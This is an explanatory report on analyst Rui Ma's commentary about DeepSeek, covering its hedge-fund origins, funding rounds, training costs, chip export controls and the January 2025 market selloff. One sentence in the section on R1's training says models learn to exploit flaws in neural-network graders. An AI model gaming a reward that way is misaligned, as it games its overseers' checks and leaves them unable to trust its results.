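# Rui Ma's commentary on DeepSeek and the January 2025 market reaction

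## Who Rui Ma is and how she accounts for DeepSeek's origins in a hedge fund

Rui Ma is an analyst of Chinese technology who lives in the San Francisco Bay Area and explains Chinese companies to Western investors and executives. DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou, in eastern China. It grew out of High-Flyer, a quant fund, which trades using mathematical models and software instead of human stock-picking. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as o1, the leading model of its kind from the American company OpenAI, at a small fraction of the price. A week later American technology shares fell sharply. Few people outside China had heard of DeepSeek before then, and Ma was one of the people who explained the company to them.

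### Ma's work and her interests

Ma began in traditional finance and then moved to early-stage investing, according to AI Proem's *Investment themes from China's internet era to AI era*, a podcast interview with her. The venture capital firm a16z writes in a short biography that her research business, Tech Buzz China, dates from 2018 and aims to educate investors, funds and entrepreneurs about Chinese products and strategies.

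In October 2026 she told the podcast host Bernard Leong (2026), in *Mapping the China AI Ecosystem with Rui Ma*, that after they last spoke in 2023 she had spent two years at a small AI startup in Silicon Valley, where she oversaw sales and some of the operations. In 2023 at least half of her firm's research was still about e-commerce and similar platforms, but by 2026 almost all of it was about AI and robotics, with some on new energy and semiconductors.

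She now spends two to four weeks of every quarter in China, and she takes investors and executives with her. A spin-off runs youth trips. This gives her access that most commentators on DeepSeek never had. The trips are also a business, which does better when Westerners think Chinese technology is worth travelling to see. Reletter's *Tech Buzz China Insider*, a directory entry for her newsletter, lists hundreds of paid subscribers. Leong also introduces her as an investor. She told him that most of her travellers come because China's economy is too large to ignore, and not necessarily to buy shares, and she called herself a techno-optimist. None of this discredits her, but she is likely to lean towards finding Chinese companies important.

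### The releases of winter 2024–25, and some terms

The reporters Liu and Qu (2025), in a cover story for Caixin Weekly, give the dates of the releases:

- 26 December 2024: DeepSeek releases V3, a general-purpose language model.
- 15 January 2025: it launches an app for ordinary users.
- 20 January 2025: it releases R1.
- 27 January 2025: the app tops the free charts of Apple's App Store in both China and the US, as KrASIA's *DeepSeek’s open-source AI roils markets, sending tech stocks into a tailspin* records, and the chipmaker Nvidia loses almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

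The famous $5.6 million, DeepSeek's figure for V3's final training run, had by then been public for a month.

V3 and R1 are both open-weight models, meaning that DeepSeek put their weights online, where anyone may download them and run the models on their own machines. A language model consists mostly of weights, also called parameters, which are a very large set of numbers used to predict what text comes next. OpenAI keeps the weights of its leading models on its own servers and sells access to the models. Press reports usually call DeepSeek's models "open source", which slightly overstates their openness because DeepSeek did not release its training data.

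R1 is also a reasoning model, which DeepSeek trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, while V3 answers directly. In *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, Charles Mok therefore compares R1 with o1 and V3 with GPT-4o, OpenAI's ordinary chat model at the time. Every word of the intermediate steps takes computation, so answering a hard question can cost far more than giving a quick reply.

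Much of the commentary in January 2025 blurred the distinction between training and inference. Training sets a model's parameters. The developer feeds in trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words), and the chips repeatedly calculate how to adjust each parameter to improve the model's predictions slightly. Inference is running the finished model to answer users. The developer pays for a training run once, but pays for inference each time a user asks a question.

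Training and inference also strain hardware differently. Ryan Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, an analysis he wrote with Tech Buzz China, explains that training requires enormous amounts of calculation, while inference often has to wait for the chips to move the model and the conversation through memory. The late stages of training combine the two. In reinforcement learning, the method behind reasoning models, the model generates many candidate answers, a scoring system grades them, and the developer adjusts the parameters towards the better ones. Generating the answers, which is effectively inference, takes most of the time.

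### What Ma has said about DeepSeek, and where

No dated post, newsletter or interview of Rui Ma's on DeepSeek from December 2024 to February 2025 has turned up, so the available record doesn't show what she thought during the selloff. Ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of rui ma* lists her discussing the video game *Black Myth: Wukong* in September 2024 and then nothing until April 2025, apart from an Italian radio show with a baritone of the same name. The index covers only podcasts, and Ma also posts on X and publishes a newsletter, so she may well have reacted in writing at the time. This account relies on her later statements.

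- **3 and 17 April 2025.** Ma gave a two-part interview to Todd Embley, host of The Negotiation, a podcast about doing business in Asia. The first part was on the US–China AI race. Its topics included DeepSeek's rise and effect on Chinese AI, American export controls, and how open-source collaboration differs between the two countries. The second part turned to cars, robots and the role of Western media in shaping views of Chinese innovation. Only the episode descriptions survive in writing, so they establish her subjects and not her arguments.
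- **August 2025.** After a trip to China she posted a thread on X about energy, which Ivy.fm's index quotes at some length. It concerns electricity for AI in general, and the quoted passage does not mention DeepSeek.
- **2025, day unknown.** On Into Asia's *Inside China's AI Boom* she talked about what she had seen at Shanghai's World AI Conference and in the city's start-up incubators. Again only a description survives, without a word on DeepSeek.
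- **2025, day unknown.** For her AI Proem interview there is a description and a list of chapters. One chapter title has it that willingness to pay for language models "isn't there" in China. DeepSeek appears in neither the description nor the chapter list.
- **About the start of August 2026.** Tech Buzz China published the analysis with Cunningham, which tests technical claims that DeepSeek's founder made to investors. Cunningham led the evaluation and the piece carries no byline of Ma's, so it counts as her firm's work and not as her own words.
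- **16 October 2026.** The Leong interview is the only one with a transcript. Leong's summary puts DeepSeek among the "cost curve rebels" and credits cheap Chinese AI to brutal domestic competition, with no export plan behind it. The label stands in his summary, and it may be his phrase or hers.

### How a quant fund came to own an AI lab

Ma does not tell the story of High-Flyer anywhere in that record. It comes mainly from Liang Wenfeng, who started both the fund and the lab, and from the reporters who sought him out in January 2025. Liang avoids publicity. According to a Reuters profile, carried by Fidelity as *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, he had given two media interviews, both to the Chinese outlet Waves, in 2023 and 2024.

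Liang studied AI at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou. Early on, a friend tried to recruit him to build flying machines in a poor district of Shenzhen, which most people thought was nonsense. The friend later founded the drone maker DJI, according to Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023). Liang went into trading instead and co-founded High-Flyer in 2015. By 2019 the fund managed 10 billion yuan, about $1.4 billion (Fortune, 2025).

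High-Flyer bought graphics processors (GPUs) because it used AI to pick stocks, and software that learns patterns from market data runs well on these chips, which are also used to train language models. According to NTD's *The Man Behind the Chinese Hedge Fund That Spooked Silicon Valley*, Liang told Waves that the fund began with 100 GPUs in 2015 and had 1,000 in 2019 and 10,000 by 2021. High-Flyer wired the chips into two clusters, both named Firefly. The first had about 1,100 GPUs, and the second had about 10,000 Nvidia A100s, the company's leading AI chip at the time.

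Whether by luck or foresight, High-Flyer bought the A100s before the US restricted sales of such chips to China in 2022. According to Fortune, this gave DeepSeek an advantage over many smaller Chinese rivals. High-Flyer already owned a data centre full of the chips, while a startup that wanted to train a large model in 2023 had to raise money and then find chips it could no longer legally import.

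The fund was by then in trouble. *Liang Wenfeng built DeepSeek in the shadow of a hedge fund rout* (2025), a Bloomberg story republished by TechCentral, recounts that around the turn of 2022 the fund apologised profusely to its investors for losing their money in a rough period for Chinese stocks. On 28 January 2022 it publicly denied that quant traders had caused a market plunge with coordinated selling. Jiang, Cao and colleagues report in the South China Morning Post that in 2022 regulatory pressure on the business mounted, and that a donor using the pseudonym "an ordinary little pig", reportedly Liang, gave 138 million yuan to Chinese charities.

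The fund's losses could at most partly explain the lab. The big GPU purchases came before the apology, so the losses cannot explain them. The losses may have made a second use for the GPUs more attractive, though Liang has not said so.

On 11 April 2023 High-Flyer announced its move into language models, quoting the film director François Truffaut's advice to young filmmakers. Liang gave Waves his first interview in May. He then set up DeepSeek as a separate company on 17 July, according to Wikipedia's *DeepSeek-LLM*. *What is China's DeepSeek* (Rai and Purnell, Bloomberg, 2025) puts its registered capital at 10 million yuan, a trivial sum next to the value of the chips. High-Flyer owned and funded the lab, and in January 2025 the newsletter ChinaTalk wrote that DeepSeek had still taken no outside funding. DeepSeek preferred to hire people born around 1998 with no more than five years of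 work experience, and it had about 160 staff in 2025.

According to NTD's account of the 2023 interview, Liang was looking for other funders alongside High-Flyer. By 2024, he was saying that chips, not money, held the company back. DeepSeek seems to have started without outside investors partly because of circumstance, not just principle, and Liang later found he didn't need them.

### Ma's words beside Liang's

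On Leong's podcast in April 2023, Ma made her most useful remark about these origins while discussing another subject, why China's technology giants had missed ChatGPT. Ivy.fm's index preserves the passage. She had asked people connected with several of the top Chinese labs, and they all said that OpenAI itself probably had no idea what would come of its work. She said generative AI had needed "a lot of investment without knowing what was going to transpire."

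High-Flyer had announced its plans less than three weeks earlier. If Ma was right about the giants, the opportunity was there for a company with chips, money and no need to justify the project to shareholders. Liang's description of High-Flyer fits that closely. He described the work as a passion project that his team pursued out of curiosity, and ChinaTalk notes that he stressed the value of innovation without immediate monetisation in both of his interviews. However, Ma did not connect her remark to his fund, so the link is an inference. Her point also explains only why the giants were late, not why DeepSeek did better than the other Chinese startups that raised money in 2023. The stock of A100s is the more concrete reason for that.

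By October 2026 she had shifted her emphasis to customers. She told Leong that China is "a very price-sensitive market", with lower incomes than rich countries and a larger share of manufacturing, and that it is therefore heading for intelligence "too cheap to meter". This explains well why Chinese labs in general charge little, but it is a weak explanation of DeepSeek's beginnings, because a lab funded by a hedge fund's profits feels much less pressure from customers than its competitors do.

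The facts about DeepSeek's origins come from Liang's interviews, which call for the usual caution about a founder describing himself. The first is somewhat more credible because he gave it in May 2023, before DeepSeek existed as a company and twenty months before it was famous, when he had little public image to protect. His GPU counts and his account of the funding agree with later reporting, but nobody can check his claim that he was motivated by curiosity.

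### Outside money in 2026

High-Flyer was DeepSeek's sole backer until June 2026, when DeepSeek closed its first institutional round. The Tech Buzz China analysis dates the round to July, but *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reported that it closed on 16 June, and two days later *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) described how Liang had led it. The July date probably comes from confusion with later events. A transcript of Liang's private session with investors leaked, and on 25 July Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek had paused a planned follow-on round, with Liang reportedly frustrated by the leak.

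机器之心's *DeepSeek首次融资落地* ("DeepSeek's first financing lands") has the fullest breakdown of the round's size. DeepSeek opened the round in April and raised more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion, at a valuation above $50 billion. Liang put in 20 billion yuan of his own money. The internet company Tencent invested 10 billion, the battery maker CATL 5 billion, and JD.com, NetEase and IDG Capital 3 billion each.

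The terms largely preserved DeepSeek's independence. Outside investors had to put their money into limited partnerships that Liang manages rather than into DeepSeek itself. They received financial information and priority in future funding rounds, but no voting rights, and they cannot sell for five years. Liang's team also asked to check the identity of everyone behind the participating funds. The only exception was a state fund for the AI industry, which invested 1 billion yuan directly, with voting rights and no lock-up. According to 机器之心, rising computing costs and competition for researchers had made it hard for DeepSeek to keep relying on High-Flyer's profits.

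By October DeepSeek was raising money again. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Tony Peng, 2026) collected reports of a round of at least $12 billion backed by Tencent, and CNBC's sources put the figure as high as $15 billion. Even the lower figure is more than one and a half times what the company raised in June.

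## What DeepSeek's models cost to train and how it worked with restricted chips

Ma has spoken a little about chips, but no comment from her on the $5.6 million figure has turned up. In September 2022, a month before the US export controls on advanced chips, she told Leong that China was trying to build backups for "choke point technologies" in case of sanctions. She thought it was ten years behind in the most sophisticated machines and processes, and some people thought 20, according to the passage in Ivy.fm's index. By April 2025 her emphasis seems to have shifted. According to The Negotiation's episode description, she highlighted "the resilience and adaptability of Chinese AI firms" under those controls. The wording is the podcast's, but it fits a popular account of DeepSeek as a lab that was short of good chips and learned to do more with fewer. The technical record only partly supports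 that account.

### The $5.576 million

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of V3's final training run, the one that produced the released model, at $5.576 million. The run took 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour) on the H800, a chip Nvidia made for China to comply with the 2022 rules. The report assumes a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek used its own cluster of 2,048 H800s, which would need about 57 days for the run, so the total is a notional rent rather than an amount anyone paid.

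The same paragraph of the report says that the figure excludes earlier research and "ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation, researchers retrain a model without one of its components to see how much that component contributes, and a lab may run many of them before it settles on a design. The figure also excludes salaries, because the engineers calculated it by multiplying GPU-hours by a rental price. It probably leaves out some of the computation that went into V3 as well. In the last stage of training, DeepSeek used outputs from an early model of the R1 series to teach V3 to reason better. That stage took 5,000 GPU-hours, far too few to have included training the R1-series model.

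DeepSeek gave no cost for R1 when it released the model. The first estimate appeared in Nature in September 2025, according to The Sun Malaysia's *DeepSeek spent only US$294,000 on R1 training* (2025). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner, took about 198 hours to train on 512 H800s, and that R1 took about 80 hours on the same chips.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
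|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: reinforcement learning | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

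The $294,000 comes on top of V3's cost because DeepSeek built R1 from V3-Base, the model as it stood after pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training both would cost about $5.9 million at the same rental rate. R1's figure also excludes trial runs, which DeepSeek did on its older A100 chips with a 30-billion-parameter model.

### The $1.6 billion

Four days after the selloff, the research firm SemiAnalysis published a very different estimate in *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025): about $1.6 billion for DeepSeek's servers and another $944 million to operate them. The firm believed that DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800, the unrestricted H100 and the H20, a later and weaker model for China. The German technology site heise breaks the estimate down into 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s from the grey market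 and 30,000 H20s, in addition to High-Flyer's 10,000 older A100s.

It is hard to see how High-Flyer could have paid for all this. A fund's income is its fees, not the money it manages for clients. If High-Flyer charged the traditional hedge fund fees of 2% a year plus 20% of gains on the $1.4 billion it managed in 2019, and made a return of 20%, it would have earned about $84 million that year. At that rate, it would need about 19 years of fees to pay for servers worth $1.6 billion.

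That objection has some force, but High-Flyer may have earned far more in later years, and its owners could also invest their own money. Liang himself put nearly $3 billion into the June 2026 round, more than the estimated cost of the servers. The estimate may also exceed what DeepSeek had paid for, since Patel and colleagues wrote that it still had many H20s on order. They were more confident that DeepSeek had spent over $500 million on GPUs, which seems the safer number.

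In January they argued that DeepSeek had not disclosed how much computation R1 took because the figure would show it had more GPUs than its public account implied. They were probably wrong, since DeepSeek later reported using 512 chips for R1, a quarter as many as in the cluster that trained V3.

The $5.576 million and $1.6 billion figures can both be right because they measure different things. The first is roughly what it would cost to rent the chips for one training run if you already knew exactly what to do. The second is the cost of owning the machines that DeepSeek and High-Flyer used for years for research, training, trading and answering users, and still had when V3 was finished. Patel and colleagues call the $6 million headline figure wrong, and it is wrong as the cost of developing V3, which would fall somewhere between the two. Cunningham estimates that the final run may account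 for a fifth or less of the computation used to develop a current large model. If the same held for V3, the project would have used at least $28 million of computation at DeepSeek's assumed rental rate, excluding salaries.

Every leading lab has such extra costs, as The New York Times' *How did DeepSeek build its AI with less money?* (2025) points out, so they don't by themselves make DeepSeek's figure misleading. The problem was comparing it with American figures, such as the more than $100 million that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said GPT-4 cost to train. Lennart Heim of the think tank RAND explained that the two figures measured different things, according to TBPN Digest's *RAND researcher on DeepSeek's real lesson, export control failures* (2025). Altman never said what his included. Lyons (2025), in *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3*, calculates that 30,000 GPUs at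 $3 an hour for 50 days would alone cost $108 million, but Altman's figure may just as well have included failed runs, data and staff. Lyons also notes that a large number helps an American lab that is raising capital, while a small one makes a Chinese lab that is short of chips look good.

Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, gave a closer comparison when he wrote that his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $20–40 million, V3 was about four to seven times cheaper, not twenty times. Timing explains part of the remaining gap. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls fourfold each year. GPT-4o was seven months old when V3 came out, so on that trend the cost of matching it would have fallen by more than half. The savings were still real, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek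 was the first to achieve them.

### How DeepSeek saved computation

The largest saving came from V3's design as a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small part of its parameters for each token. Such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that scores them and sends each token to the few with the highest scores, eight in V3's case. V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, but only 37 billion are active for any one token. A rule of thumb, which Cunningham also uses, puts the arithmetic operations in pre-training at six times the active parameters times the number of tokens:

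6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

With all 671 billion parameters active, the result would be about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, or 18 times as many. This comparison overstates the practical saving, because a model with every parameter active would probably have been better than V3, and a lab that only wanted V3's quality could have trained a smaller one.

The rule can also help check whether DeepSeek reported its training honestly. Dividing 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the 2.664 million GPU-hours of pre-training gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. An H800 is rated at just under 1,000 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit. DeepSeek therefore needed between a sixth and a third of the chip's rated speed. That is ordinary for a large training run, so hidden chips aren't needed to explain the final run.

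When the router in a mixture-of-experts model sends too many tokens to a few experts, the others tend to learn little and their chips sit idle. The usual remedy is to penalise imbalance during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added an adjustable bias to each expert's score, lowering the bias slightly when the expert was overloaded and raising it when the expert was underused. The bias affects which experts receive each token, but not how much weight their outputs get.

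DeepSeek also did most of V3's multiplication in FP8, a format that stores each number in 8 bits instead of the usual 16. This saves memory and in theory doubles the speed, but 8 bits cover a narrow range of values. Engineers normally rescale a whole array of numbers so that the largest just fits, and a single extreme value can then push the rest towards zero. DeepSeek rescaled small groups separately (128 numbers at a time for the data passing through the model), so that an extreme value affected only its own group. It kept the most sensitive parts of the model in higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version. DeepSeek's engineers describe V3 as the first proof that FP8 works at very large scale. Patel and colleagues counter that leading American labs had been training in FP8 for some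 time. Both claims could be true if those labs had not published their results.

DeepSeek's work on communication between chips is the most closely related to the export controls. An H800 calculates as fast as an H100, but Nvidia halved the speed of its NVLink, which connects chips in the same server. Slow connections badly hurt a mixture-of-experts model because its experts sit on different chips and tokens have to move between them. DeepSeek spread V3's experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers, and found that moving data would take about as long as the calculation. Its scheduling method, DualPipe, handles two batches at once, so the chips can calculate on one while the other's data are in transit. The engineers also sent each token to at most four servers, and set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage the traffic. They wrote some of the code in PTX, a low-level language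 for Nvidia chips that programmers seldom use. Lyons thinks the US government made this necessary.

That is only partly convincing. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists bandwidths of 160 gigabytes a second for NVLink and 50 for InfiniBand, the network between servers. The tightest bottleneck was therefore InfiniBand, which Nvidia had not slowed down for China. An American lab training the same model on H100s would have faced the same bottleneck and benefited from much of the same engineering.

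Another of DeepSeek's methods, multi-head latent attention, mostly saves money after training. As a language model generates text, it uses the earlier tokens in the conversation, and it stores two sets of numbers for each one to avoid repeating work. In a long conversation, these numbers take up a lot of the chip's memory. DeepSeek's models store one short, compressed list per token and reconstruct what they need from it, which Patel and colleagues say reduces this storage by about 93%. They also say the method took a team several months to develop. V3 inherited it from the earlier V2, so its development is one example of a cost that the $5.576 million leaves out.

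R1's training was cheap for other reasons. DeepSeek used questions whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with known results and coding problems with tests. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and DeepSeek scored each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the right answers score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes answers like the right ones more likely. Scoring answers this way removes the need for a second large model, which the standard method trains to judge how well the first is doing. DeepSeek also avoided using a neural network to grade the reasoning, because it had found that models learn to exploit the flaws in such graders.

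R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. But its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and further rounds of training to produce R1.

### Did the export controls work?

V3 is good evidence that the first version of the US chip controls had a loophole, but it doesn't show much about how a tighter version would work. According to Heim, as TBPN Digest summarises him, American officials set the limit on connection speed wrongly in 2022, knew it within a month and took a year to correct it. Nvidia designed the H800, the chip DeepSeek used, to stay within the flawed limit, and Chinese companies could buy it legally until the US barred it in 2023. Many commentators took DeepSeek's efficiency as evidence that the controls had failed, as Gregory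 Allen noted in testimony to a committee of Congress, but they overlooked how DeepSeek obtained its chips.

A second view, held by John Bansemer and Kyle Miller of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is that the controls, by limiting computing, likely prompted some of DeepSeek's innovations. But DeepSeek had other reasons to make its models efficient. Allen points out that algorithmic trading firms often run their own data centres and look for unorthodox ways to speed them up, and he sees High-Flyer's habits in DeepSeek's methods. DeepSeek was also competing on price. According to ChinaTalk's translation of an article on the company, it offered V2 in May 2024 at 1 yuan per million tokens, about a seventh of the price of Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Charging that little, it needed efficient models whatever chips it owned. The controls probably had some influence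 on its work on slow connections, and less on its other innovations.

UTS's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* quotes a translated 2024 interview in which Liang blamed "the export control on advanced chips" for holding DeepSeek back. In a remark quoted by Mok, he also said that Chinese chip development had stalled because it lacked the support of a technical community.

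His complaint is compatible with DeepSeek's efficiency. A method that halves the computation for a model helps a lab with 100,000 chips as much as one with 10,000. DeepSeek published its methods, and Patel and colleagues expected Western labs to copy them almost immediately. After that, DeepSeek would again be behind by roughly the difference in chips. Ma's theme of resilience also fits this, but the description of her interview does not include her view of how much the controls had hurt Chinese labs.

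### Huawei's chips in 2026

DeepSeek has since found a partial substitute in Huawei's Ascend chips. On 24 April 2026, it released a preview of its V4 model, which it said it had optimised for those chips. In the leaked investor session, Liang reportedly said DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's latest. Cunningham tests this claim in the analysis he led for Ma's firm.

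He finds Liang's four-to-one ratio reasonable for inference, because Huawei's chips are less far behind in memory speed than in raw calculation. He estimates that the 16,000 chips could realistically process 3.1–4.8 trillion tokens a day with V4 Pro, the larger model, or 11–17 trillion if most of the work went to the smaller V4 Flash. He puts demand for DeepSeek's paid services at 3–10 trillion tokens a day, so Huawei's chips could plausibly handle most of DeepSeek's business and much of its reinforcement learning.

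Training a new model from scratch is much harder for Ascend chips. It takes more calculation, and the whole cluster has to exchange updates constantly, so one slow or broken machine can hold up thousands of others. Cunningham estimates that one GB300, Nvidia's high-end chip, does the training work of eight to ten Ascends. At that rate, DeepSeek's 16,000 chips would do the training work of only 1,600–2,000 GB300s, half of Liang's figure or less. Reuters reported that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips for some of V4's training, but neither that report nor Huawei's own statement establishes that they did the pre-training.

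Chinese chips can train large models if a company has enough of them. The delivery company Meituan reported training a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham considers this technically feasible, though the model falls short of the best. He estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's newer chips would need about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146, for a training run on the scale of Kimi K3, a leading model from DeepSeek's Chinese rival Moonshot. By his estimate, the same number of GB300s could in theory finish in about five days.

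According to the analysis, export controls can still slow Chinese developers and raise their costs, but the controls increasingly affect how developers design their models and clusters more than whether they can build them. DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to use Nvidia's chips for their most important training runs.

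## What the selloff and the media alarm got right and wrong

On Monday 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, almost 17%. Semafor's *US tech stocks tumble following launch of China’s DeepSeek* (2025) calls this the largest one-day loss for any company in history. The technology-heavy Nasdaq fell 3.1%, the broader S&P 500 fell 1.5%, and the main index of American semiconductor shares fell about 9%. Vertiv, which supplies power and cooling equipment to data centres, also dropped sharply, so investors were doubting the whole construction boom and not just one chip maker. Nvidia's shares recovered modestly on Tuesday, according to The China Week (2025), but by Thursday morning they were still down 13.27% for the week (Mason, 2025, *China-US AI War Heats Up*).

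V3's training cost and R1 itself were already public before the selloff, so only the attention was new. Mason links the fall in share prices to the news that DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's download rankings. TechCentral's *US Big Tech gets a Chinese reality check* (2025) also quotes the investor David Bahnsen as saying that the valuations of many AI companies offered "no margin of error".

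### From a cheap model to an overvalued chip maker

The investors' reasoning went roughly like this:

1. DeepSeek trained a model about as good as OpenAI's best with far less computing power, and on weaker chips.
2. Other developers can do the same, so they will buy fewer advanced chips than they had planned.
3. Nvidia's share price assumes that its sales will keep growing fast, so the price is too high.

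Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gave a similar explanation in NPR Illinois' *Is the Chinese company DeepSeek an existential threat to America's AI industry?* He said people had assumed that reaching the frontier took tens or hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips, and DeepSeek had done it for much less. He added that DeepSeek had given its model away, which threatened any company hoping to sell access to one.

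The claim that DeepSeek had cut the cost of training was exaggerated, because the $5.6 million figure covers only the final training run, but the savings were real. The conclusion that demand for chips would therefore fall is much weaker, because it assumes that demand for AI is fixed and leaves out the chips needed to run models after training.

Ma has made no known comment on this reasoning. One chapter of her 2025 interview with AI Proem is titled "AI bubble?", but there is no record of her answer. She came closest in October 2026, when Leong asked her what happens once intelligence is cheap enough to embed everywhere, from office software to factories and robots. She replied that this is "exactly where China is trying to get to". If she is right, cheap AI means far more use of AI, which contradicts step 2. But she was talking about China's economy and drew no conclusion about chip makers.

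### The bears, Jensen Huang and the Jevons paradox

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2025), a long-standing critic of language models, argued that Stargate, a $500 billion plan for American AI infrastructure, might make little sense after DeepSeek. He also argued that the US might do better to fund new techniques that are harder to copy. R1 was about 27 times cheaper than o1, and the journalist Garrison Lovely argued in February 2025 that this made it even harder for American AI companies ever to turn a profit.

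Chatham House's *Low-cost Chinese AI models forge ahead, even in the US* (2025) restated the bearish case that November. It compares the estimated $4.6 million cost of training Moonshot's Kimi K2 model with the billions OpenAI spends on research and development. This repeats the mistake people made with V3, comparing the cost of one training run with a company's whole research budget. The price comparison is fairer. A million output tokens cost $15 from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $2.50 from Kimi K2 Thinking, a sixfold difference.

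Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave his first public response in a February 2025 interview, reported in *Jensen Huang says investors got it wrong over DeepSeek stock selloff* (Nolan, 2025). He said investors had reacted to R1 as if to say "Oh my gosh, AI is finished". Huang said they were wrong to assume that a developer spends heavily on pre-training and then runs the model cheaply, because post-training, where models learn to reason, also takes a huge amount of computing. In its January statement, Nvidia had also mentioned "test-time scaling", meaning that a model often answers better if it computes for longer before replying.

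Huang had an interest in saying this, but R1, as a reasoning model, was a good example of his point. People with less to gain from Nvidia's share price agreed with him. On 26 January, the day before the selloff, dozens of Chinese AI researchers, investors and industry insiders met at a closed-door event hosted by the venture capital firm Shixiang. One of their main conclusions, in ChinaTalk's translation, was that "demand for compute remains strong and no company has enough".

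A more general argument against the selloff comes from the 19th-century British economist William Stanley Jevons. He noticed that when technology made the use of a resource more efficient, people could use more of it in total. Fortune (2025) applied this "Jevons paradox" to AI chips on the day of the selloff, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, invoked it too. The week before, at Davos, Nadella had called DeepSeek's model "super impressive" (Fortune, 2025).

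The paradox doesn't hold automatically. If the price per task falls tenfold, total spending rises only if use grows more than tenfold. Suppose a company runs a million tasks a month at $1 each, and the price then drops to 10 cents. If it now runs 5 million tasks, its monthly spending falls from $1 million to $500,000. At 10 million tasks its spending is unchanged, and at 30 million it triples.

If each task now needs a tenth of the computation, demand for chips will rise only if use grows more than tenfold. If the price fell because the seller accepted a smaller profit, each task needs as many chips as before, so any growth in use will increase demand for chips.

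Prices had been falling steeply for two years. The Information reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's price for a GPT-4-level model had fallen by more than 85% since early 2023. Use of such a model would have had to rise to at least 6.7 times its early 2023 level (1 ÷ 0.15) to keep spending on it constant.

### What happened to spending

Total spending on chips rose. Nvidia's revenue grew from $130.5 billion in the financial year ending January 2025 to $215.9 billion the next year. Early in 2026, Google's parent Alphabet forecast capital spending of $175–185 billion for the year, about double its 2025 figure, and Amazon forecast about $200 billion. Both were spending heavily on AI data centres. Nvidia's shares had recovered most of their losses by 21 February 2025, according to Nolan.

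Customers were also spending more. In July 2026 Fortune (2026) described startups and Fortune 500 companies quietly adopting Chinese models to rein in their "spiraling AI budgets". Tokens had become much cheaper, but companies were still paying more in total, as the Jevons argument predicts. DeepSeek also needed Nvidia. *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* (2026) reports that Liang spoke candidly to investors about China's dependence on Nvidia chips.

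The prediction behind the selloff, that efficient training would soon reduce demand for chips, was wrong. But these figures don't show what Nvidia would have sold if DeepSeek had never published its methods, and they don't rule out that companies are overbuilding.

The worry about companies that sell models has proved more accurate. Liu (2026), in *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, reported in August that OpenAI would cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and Terra by 20%, while Anthropic had dropped a plan to raise the price of Sonnet 5. OpenAI would need five times as much usage of Luna to earn the same revenue from it. Investors who feared this kind of competition in January 2025 could not sell shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, which were private, but they could sell Nvidia, which was much less exposed to it.

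### A company from nowhere and a "Sputnik moment"

The press and politicians drew wider conclusions than investors did, and Ma has commented on the coverage only in general terms. Ivy.fm lists "countering bias" among the topics of the second part of her April 2025 interview on The Negotiation, which suggests that she found some of the coverage slanted, though the phrase is the podcast's. She is not known to have addressed the Sputnik comparison, the claim of a state operation, or distillation.

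A Fortune headline from January 2025 described Liang as coming "out of nowhere", which was true for most readers but not for specialists. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* recounts that DeepSeek released its first model in November 2023 and several more over the following year. SemiAnalysis's chief analyst thought the V2 paper might be the best of 2024. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, likewise says that keen analysts had followed the company, but the broader American discussion did not see its success coming.

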